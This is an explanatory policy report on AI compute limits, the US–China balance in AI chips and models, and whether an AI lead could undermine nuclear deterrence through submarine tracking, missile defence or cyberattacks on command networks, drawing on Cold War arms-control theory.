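# Limits on AI computing power, the balance of power and strategic stability between states

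## What do balance of power and strategic stability mean, and why limit compute?

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems, and also the amount of calculation those systems perform. A limit on compute restricts how much of it a state has or what the state may do with it. Two states can agree on a limit, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ceilings for nuclear missiles, or one state can impose a limit on another by refusing to sell it chips.

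Much of the interest in limiting AI computing power comes from fear of war. The United States and China are the main competitors in advanced AI, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a state that expects its rival to gain a massive technological lead might take military action to prevent it. Judging whether a limit would ease or worsen that fear requires ideas that strategists developed before modern AI, mostly while thinking about nuclear weapons.

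### Balance of power

The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and technological strength among states. A government cannot tell from this balance alone whether any state has a reason to start a war.

If two states each keep a hundred missiles in the open, with several warheads on every missile, whichever fires first can destroy the other's whole force with a fraction of its own. Their forces are equal, yet in a crisis each government has a strong reason to fire first, because it could have nothing left to fire if it waits. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that vulnerable weapons aimed at similar weapons would tempt even states content with the status quo to strike first. Albert Wohlstetter had already criticized the habit of matching Soviet bombers and rockets in number. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a late-1950s RAND paper,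 he wrote that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", meaning forces that can survive an attack and hit back.

An unequal balance can also be fairly calm. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could defend its home waters, while the larger American fleet had no protected bases near enough to threaten them. Jervis counts this among the most ambitious attempts to help both sides defend themselves, and considers it a success for a time. But the exact ratio mattered a great deal. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said the ten-point difference would make an American attack possible. Negotiators over compute could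 find it just as hard to agree on a ratio, and they would have less evidence to guide them, since no one has fought the kind of war that would show which ratio is safe.

### Strategic stability

Cold War strategists used "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side had reason to attack first. Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the economist Thomas Schelling, Wohlstetter and their colleagues had Pearl Harbor in mind and feared a surprise nuclear attack. Their remedy was mutual vulnerability. If each side could survive an attack and still destroy the attacker, neither could gain by launching one. By this reasoning, missiles hidden in submarines were considered stabilising because an enemy could not easily find them. Defences that protected cities were considered destabilising because a government whose people were safe from retaliation would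 have less reason not to attack. The 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences owed a good deal to this argument.

The narrowest definition of strategic stability in use combines crisis stability, where no state has any incentive to use nuclear weapons first, with arms-race stability, where no state has any incentive to build up its nuclear force. James Acton, in a 2013 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, takes this definition from Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks. Applied to AI, it requires that no state gain by attacking first, whether the target is a missile field or a data centre, or by racing to build more.

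PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) ties this narrow definition to an official text, the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1 June 1990, held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. In it, the two governments committed to seeking agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. They intended to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, tell each other every January what changes in numbers they planned for the year, and check compliance with satellites and on-site inspections. The statement covers crisis stability explicitly, but arms-race stability only indirectly, through reductions and predictability. It also lists accident, miscalculation, terrorism and "unexpected technological breakthrough" as possible causes of nuclear war, and the last of these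 is close to what people now fear from AI.

Scholars have never settled what strategic stability means. Acton observes that people who want to redefine the term have not agreed on a definition, and Payne and Dodge (2021), in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, argue that Russia and China use the phrase to soothe Western audiences while pursuing goals that contradict it. Gavin objects on historical grounds that accidents, surprise attacks and arms races have rarely been the main causes of modern wars, which mostly grew out of political decisions. The superpowers reached their understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and their relations deteriorated in the 1970s, after they had accepted parity and signed treaties.

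Gavin does not claim that stability caused the later breakdown, and his history is consistent with the missile example above, since some arrangements of weapons do reward whoever shoots first. But it undermines any hope that a well-designed limit will produce good relations by itself. In the 1970s, once treaties had capped the number of weapons, both sides put their money into quality, and the United States spent its share on accuracy, stealth and speed. A cap on chips could similarly push states towards better algorithms.

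### The security dilemma

Jervis used the security dilemma to explain why states that want only to be safe so often arm against each other. One state's efforts to protect itself usually make others less secure, and the others respond. For example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended.

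The dilemma is most severe when a state would suffer badly from holding back while its rival did not. Jervis cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Disputes about racing for advanced AI depend on much the same estimate of how much harm a rival's lead would do. A state can wait and see if it could withstand being cheated for a while. Otherwise, it will treat every ambiguous sign as a threat.

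In Jervis's account, two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into questions of cost and timing. On cost, he asks how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on weapons of attack. If fifty cents is enough and one side adds 100 units of force, the other restores its safety with 50, the first answers with 25, and the build-up tapers off at a total of 200. If offsetting a dollar of attack takes more than a dollar, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. On timing, he asks whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand. The cost of defence therefore affects arms-race stability, and the reward for striking early affects crisis stability. Nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, but because the attacker would be destroyed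 in turn, Jervis treats secure deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence.

His other variable is whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If they do, peaceful states can recognise one another, and the weapons an aggressor builds give other states warning. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
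| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and crises reward whoever strikes first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be reasonably secure at once |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where the two uses are so alike and so entangled that an inspector could not check one without exposing secrets about the other. A drone network built to monitor crops, for example, could scout a battlefield after small changes. They think governments could deliberately make the uses somewhat easier to distinguish, for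 instance by running military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks. Rockets provide a precedent. Long-range missiles and space launchers were at first deployed in similar ways in the 1960s, but became easy to distinguish once the superpowers buried their missiles in remote silos and left the launchers above ground.

Whether AI favours attack or defence is much less clear. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an AI able to find new ways into enemy computers should also be able to find and fix security flaws in its owner's. He concludes that the net effect is uncertain when both sides have similar systems. But the fear behind most proposals for limits is that one side will have much better systems than the other. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point reaches a similar conclusion about the search for hidden nuclear forces, because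 AI could improve the sensors that look for submarines but also multiply the decoys that fool them. So AI belongs in the top row of the table, but no one can yet say which column it belongs in.

Governments will act on what they believe about this, right or wrong. In 1914, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence, but Europe's leaders believed that attacking gave the advantage and hurried to strike. Karl Mueller, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that what leaders expect AI to do matters more for deterrence than how fast it actually progresses.

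### Arms control between enemies

If two rivals can frighten each other without meaning to, they have something to bargain about. Schelling and Morton Halperin built *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on this premise. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were both partly trapped by their military technology. They defined arms control by its recognition of a common interest and of possible cooperation "even between potential enemies", a passage Jervis later quoted in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*.

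This differs from disarmament. Schelling (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, describes a field of "military collaboration with potential enemies" that could make war less likely or less violent. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in *Operations Research*, adds that rivals might also want to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for war, and notes that the level of arms need not fall. For example, replacing exposed bombers with hidden submarines might satisfy both sides without shrinking either arsenal. Similarly, an agreement on compute could restrict only the largest training runs and leave states with as many chips as before.

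Schelling did not always follow his own advice. Gavin describes a July 1961 memo in which Schelling urged President Kennedy to think of nuclear weapons in the Berlin crisis as instruments in "a war of nerve". American policy was similarly divided: the United States wanted a stable relationship with the Soviet Union, but also enough of an advantage to persuade West Germany that it didn't need its own bomb. A state that leads in AI and has allies to protect may face the same conflict if asked to accept parity.

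### Why compute

An AI chip multiplies and adds large blocks of numbers, very fast and many at a time. A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the chips run text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are and nudge each parameter to make the error smaller, over and over. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text:

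training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts often use as a unit of capacity, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that practical rate, the training would take nearly five centuries on one H100, or about seventeen days on ten thousand.

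Running a finished model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is little computation for one answer but a lot for millions of users or a large team of AI agents. Research also uses chips, because developers test ideas by training trial models and comparing the results, and most of those trials yield nothing useful. A state short of chips has to choose between these uses.

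Chips are also easier to count than anything else in AI. Each is a physical object that works in one place at a time. Very few factories can make the most advanced kinds, and large clusters sit in buildings with heavy cooling equipment and power lines. Software is harder to track because a thief can copy a finished model without removing the original, and someone who leaves a laboratory can take useful ideas with them. Progress in software also gives no obvious outward sign. The Modern War Institute essay describes how American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, and predicts no such signal when a rival crosses an important threshold in AI.

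Jervis wrote that when offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defence has the advantage, a state cannot infer its rival's intentions from the type of weapon, though the level of arms still gives important evidence. The number of AI chips a state has is similar evidence. It can also be misread in the way Jervis warned about, since a state may build up a large stock out of fear as easily as out of ambition.

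Compute is an imperfect target for limits on AI. The number of chips in a building does not show what they are being used for. Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware, and the Modern War Institute essay notes continuing disagreement over whether AI performance will keep rising with compute. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the choke points that make other technologies controllable, citing the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American chip restrictions. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that restricting chips does not stop a determined follower from building competitive models, but it is weaker evidence that chips cannot be counted, because advanced chips still come from a small number of specialised factories.

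### Kinds of limit

Proposals for limiting compute differ in how the limits would be upheld and who would decide. With a verified limit, other states can check whether a state is complying, but nothing physically stops it from breaking the limit. An enforced limit works by denying access to chips or by using hardware that blocks forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could either verify or enforce a limit. To verify one, the processor could certify that training a model took less than a given amount of computation, without disclosing the actual figure. With other settings, it could block the training run.

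A limit of either kind may be agreed or imposed. The limits on missiles envisaged in the 1990 statement were to be agreed and verified. A ban on selling chips to a rival is imposed and enforced. A seller could also impose verification alone, by supplying chips on condition that they report their location. The proposal by Petrie and colleagues extends to agreed enforcement, in which several states would have to approve a large training run before the chips would carry it out. It does not settle who would write the rules that the hardware applies, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. That choice matters at least as much as the engineering to a government deciding whether to accept such chips, because whoever controls the rules can stop that government's work.

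## How much does a lead in compute change what a state can do?

A state with more chips can train better models and run more of them, and its government can use those models to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Analysts have fairly good estimates of who has the chips. The evidence that more chips produce better models is mixed, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with a small fraction of the hardware. Estimates of how much better models add to a country's power still rest mostly on judgement.

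### American and Chinese shares

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares imply an American lead of about seven to one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, derived them from customs records and Chinese production.

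The shares differ somewhat when counted in other ways. Epoch AI, counting by owner instead of location, puts the Chinese share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the United States 75 per cent and China 15 per cent in May 2025, based on the performance of chip clusters.

The Chinese figures are the least reliable part of all these estimates. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggled chips add a lot of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. That total would then be about two million, or between 1.6 and 2.9 million if the smuggling estimate is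 the only source of error. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and proposes two separate ways to check, by counting every chip China could have bought and by working backwards from the compute its models need.

Even the high end of the estimate for China is small by American standards, since OpenAI alone probably had nearly as much compute as the whole country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 to 2.2 million.

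The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Growth has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. The computing power of the chips that companies add each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has risen about 2.5 times a year, or doubled every nine months, according to Epoch AI. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

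At 2.5-fold annual growth, the chips sold in the past year make up about 60 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold, so a state must keep adding chips to keep its lead. A country with 10 per cent of the world's stock that stopped adding to it would have 4 per cent a year later. China's own factories could offset little of such a decline in the next few years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

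### The gap in months

The best American models were about three months ahead of the best Chinese ones in the latest measurement, from 3 December 2026. If compute were all that mattered, a seven-to-one lead should produce a large gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score as each open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and a newer version had since raised the top score to 368.

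A gap of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Around its launch in October, Kimi was behind only one other model on a related index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Raschka's method also leaves out Chinese models with private weights and American models that laboratories have not released.

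Most other tests give a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* also compares hacking ability separately.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
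| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model at hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shorter gaps probably understate how far behind open models are. Stanford HAI nonetheless concluded in its 2026 report that the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". In the same chapter, it warns that benchmarks are becoming less reliable. A gap of a few points can also represent months of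 work. In Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, an 8-point gap on its index corresponded to four months. A gap of three to eight months is a fair summary of the public evidence.

### What extra chips are for

A state with more compute has an advantage even over a state with an equally good model. Suppose states A and B have the same model, but A has 800,000 H100s and B has 100,000. A can use its extra chips for larger training runs, more copies of the model, or more research.

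If state A has eight times as much compute as state B, it can train a model with nearly three times as many parameters on nearly three times as much text, by the usual rule of thumb for training compute. A could also match B's largest possible training run with an eighth of its chips and use the rest for other things. B would have to stop all its other AI work to do that run.

Larger training runs do not reliably produce better models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company behind Claude, bases its case for American chip restrictions partly on scaling laws, the finding that performance improves predictably with computing power and data. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a stake in the answer. Individual models fit the pattern only loosely. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 147 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations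 of training. Four months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 after about 4 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much training compute, but its two-point lead is within the margin of error. Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, and Moonshot had four more months of progress across the field to build on. Even so, the estimate would have to be very far off for these results to fit a tight link between training compute and ability.

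Location matters for training too, because a very large run works best on chips in one place. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

A simpler benefit of more compute is that a state can run more copies of a model. Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed could produce roughly 2,000 tokens a second. If one AI agent needs 50 tokens a second, each chip supports 40 agents, so A could run 32 million agents and B 4 million. Memory limits would cut both numbers a lot in practice, but the ratio would stay about the same. A could check eight times as much software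 for security flaws as B, or the same software in an eighth of the time.

Some tasks need very few copies of an AI model. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, an attacker hardly needs a national lead in chips. A defender probably benefits more from running many copies, because it has to check everything.

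A count of H100-equivalents can also understate the lead of whoever has the newest hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Agents depend heavily on memory and the links between chips, and both have improved more than arithmetic speed in newer chips.

The third use is research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. With eight times the chips, A can try eight times as many ideas or test them at a larger scale, but it will make fewer than eight times as many discoveries because researchers try the most promising ideas first.

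No national project controls all of a country's chips. The five largest American developers together used about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little over a third of the world's stock, and Epoch AI notes that a lot of AI compute is outside the top laboratories. A government could try to requisition the rest in an emergency. Until it did, the compute gap between the leading American and Chinese projects could be quite different from the gap between the two countries.

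### Better algorithms and diffusion

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking scored much higher 32 months later with a fifth of the training compute, so the amount needed to match GPT-4 must have halved at least every 14 months. Part of this gain only shifted computation from training to use, since newer models do more computation when they answer a question. Epoch AI's broader estimate from 2024, which EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* repeats, was a halving every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

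At the 8-month rate, B could match A's present model in about two years without buying more chips, because halving the compute required three times would close an eightfold gap. If B's stock of chips also doubled every nine months, it would need about thirteen months. Chinese developers have usually caught up faster than this with roughly a seventh of the American compute. One reason is probably diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods through published papers, open models, people who change jobs and distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Another may be that American companies use much of their extra compute to serve customers. Anthropic also credits Chinese talent, but mainly credits distillation and gaps in American export controls.

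Small models benefit as much as large ones from improvements in training. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. OLMo's developers achieved this by cleaning and selecting the training data. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

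A keeps its relative advantage as algorithms improve. If both states learn a method that halves the cost of training, A can still do eight times as much with it as B. But B reaches each fixed threshold of capability sooner than it otherwise would, and a model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if a rival has a better one. Algorithmic progress therefore shortens the period in which only the leader has a given capability, but does much less to close the gap in how widely each state can use it.

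Anthropic disputes that better algorithms can make up for missing chips at all. Discovering better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute, so Anthropic expects the state with more compute to have better algorithms too. This is a good argument about inventions the leader can keep to itself, but few seem to stay private for long, given how closely Chinese models have followed American ones.

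### AI that speeds up AI research

This could change if AI systems take over the research. Developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments. If that work produces a better model, the new model can speed up the next round of research, and the leader's advantage may grow faster than its ideas can spread.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and progress slows down. In either case, experiments hold the loop back, because they also need chips, and adding AI researchers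 doesn't add chips. A state with eight times the chips would run into this bottleneck much later.

Anthropic expects AI development to speed up as models do more of the research, and transformative AI to arrive by 2028. Segal writes that many leaders of the top laboratories believe scaling laws will continue to hold, in which case superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every field, could be three to five years away. The laboratories know their own models best, but they also profit from high expectations, and other researchers are more sceptical.

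Researchers are using AI more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures an input to research, and doubling it could produce much less than double the results.

If the loop were already accelerating, the leaders should be pulling away. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best proprietary ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a small change. Those figures cover only released models, and a laboratory's unreleased models could be further ahead.

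How much a lead matters to states depends heavily on how strong the loop becomes. If it is weak, a follower can expect to stay several months behind, as China has since 2023. If it is strong, a lead of the same few months could become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Segal thinks smaller AI powers such as Japan and India would then never catch up.

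### From capability to strength

A state that uses a model to design a better drone still needs a factory to build it. Chips need factories too, and the American lead is vulnerable here because a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres, as Stanford HAI notes. A war over Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

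China has an advantage in electricity, which Anthropic describes as abundant and cheap there, but its less efficient chips offset part of that advantage. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger, in China, gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while OpenAI's fleet gets about 920. China can compensate by using roughly twice as much electricity, but only if it has enough chips.

What a state can do with AI also depends on money and adoption. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they have less to spend on the next generation of hardware. But a country can gain a lot from slightly older models if its businesses and ministries use them. Anthropic concedes that China could overcome a deficit in model quality this way, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the competition as a test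 of each country's governance and economic model.

Military use of compute depends on politics as well as technology. The American government cannot automatically use the compute in American data centres, and has to bargain with private companies. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Segal counts military-civil fusion, China's programme for channelling civilian technology to the armed forces, among China's advantages because the Communist Party is clearly in command.

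Anthropic argues that a government could field a new AI capability in weeks. This is believable for hacking tools, which don't have to be manufactured, and a state that was ahead for only three months could do serious damage with them in that time. Physical weapons take much longer, because a military has to test them, build them in quantity and train people to use them. If an air force needs two years to do that and the rival's models are three to eight months behind, the rival will have an equally good model long before the first squadron is ready.

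## Could an AI lead overturn nuclear deterrence, and would a rival strike first?

A state that led in AI probably still could not disarm a rival with a well-hidden nuclear arsenal, because the rival could retaliate with a handful of surviving warheads. But the lead could still cause a war, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack while it can. That government would be acting on its own estimate of the danger, which may be badly wrong.

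### What a decisive advantage would require

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely, a definition taken from an unpublished paper by Coates. To gain this advantage over a nuclear power, the state leading in AI would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it considers acceptable. Coates concludes that the technical requirements make this unlikely, even if the leading state is the only one with AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work.

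Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the possibility more seriously. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state gains sweeping power over its rivals but their nuclear weapons still work, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave the rivals at its mercy. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five security problems that might arise from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. The first is the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons". James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, replies that this is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or a pre-emptive attack.

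Fearon starts from how nuclear weapons changed the balance of power. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a conflict between major powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the two allies would be in much the same position.

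To overturn deterrence, a state with an AI lead would therefore have to defeat its rival's nuclear weapons themselves. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), described three ways to do this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The leading state could destroy the whole arsenal in a first strike, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survive. It could also combine these methods, so that each needed to achieve less.

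### How complete a first strike must be

Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of sinking all ten. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99 per cent still leaves about a one in ten risk that at least one escapes, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A new detection method might instead work on every submarine or on none, which would improve the odds of sinking all ten, but the attacker could not find out which without starting the war.

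*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

Here π is the probability of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the direct cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 102. The required gain falls to about 12 at 90 per cent and about 2 at 99 per cent. AI could therefore make a first strike more tempting without guaranteeing its success, provided the attacker trusts its estimate of π.

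That estimate would be very hard to trust. A disarming strike needs thousands of steps to go right at once, against an enemy that is trying to mislead the attacker, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could calculate a reliable probability of success, because the necessary information does not exist. Lalwani imagines an AI telling the president that it knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would still have to decide whether to launch hundreds of missiles based on that claim.

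Strategists also disagree about how much retaliation is unacceptable. Most academic theorists of deterrence think that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be pointless, since the remaining tenth could devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This disagreement matters because AI is much more likely to make a partly successful strike possible than a completely successful one. If the state leading in AI cares mainly about limiting damage, it could come to see a strike as usable well before it has anything like a strategic monopoly.

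### Submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find because radar hardly penetrates seawater and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that a state with a large AI lead could still find them. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites would detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Because satellites would detect submarines only briefly, underwater drones would have to follow each one.

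Winter-Levy objects that finding submarines would take an enormous number of drones, and that a country with submarines would counter a rival's sensors. It could sabotage them, jam their signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can protect them. The Modern War Institute essay adds that AI could steer drones that imitate a submarine's behaviour. Fearon passes on a simpler suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of an enemy's navy.

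The Cold War offers some evidence on both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This advantage lasted for years because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

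Mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and AI is already good at tasks like finding trucks in large numbers of satellite images. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour and goes unseen for half an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If satellites pass every three minutes, the area shrinks to about 28 square kilometres, which a few warheads could cover. But the owner can respond cheaply with netting, tunnels and dummy trucks. Doubling the launcher's speed would also make the search area four times as large.

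Defenders can therefore protect their forces without equally good AI, though they need time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists three routes by which AI could undermine deterrence: better tracking, fast autonomous weapons that could knock out command posts, and AI advice that pushes commanders towards escalation. Such advice could cause a war even if every submarine stayed hidden.

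### Missile defence

A national missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track hundreds of objects moving at about twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Cost is the main obstacle, because an attacker can usually add missiles and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

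Pimpale's argument depends on AI reversing that relationship. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI does most of the design and engineering work, the interceptor's cost might fall to $100,000, while a rival without such AI still pays $1 million for each missile. The leading state could then build interceptors faster than the rival could build missiles.

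That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, whereas Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and decoys are cheaper than either. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his own evidence. Research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. Removing those costs would make the product two or three times cheaper, so the rest of the fall would have to come from manufacturing and materials. Pimpale expects savings there too, because engineers do much of the production work and low volumes make components expensive.

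A perfect missile shield would also leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could cross an ocean, and a government could hide small devices in an enemy's territory in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

### Command networks and the hacking jump of 2026

A cyberattack could be the quickest way to disable a nuclear deterrent, because it needs no fleet of satellites or interceptors. It could prevent missiles from being launched by blocking the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the most uncertain part of the problem, and the part where AI could plausibly make the most difference.

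In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. Open-weight models trail the leading models at hacking by about the same margin, so a state with such a lead would have only about half a year before others had the same tools.

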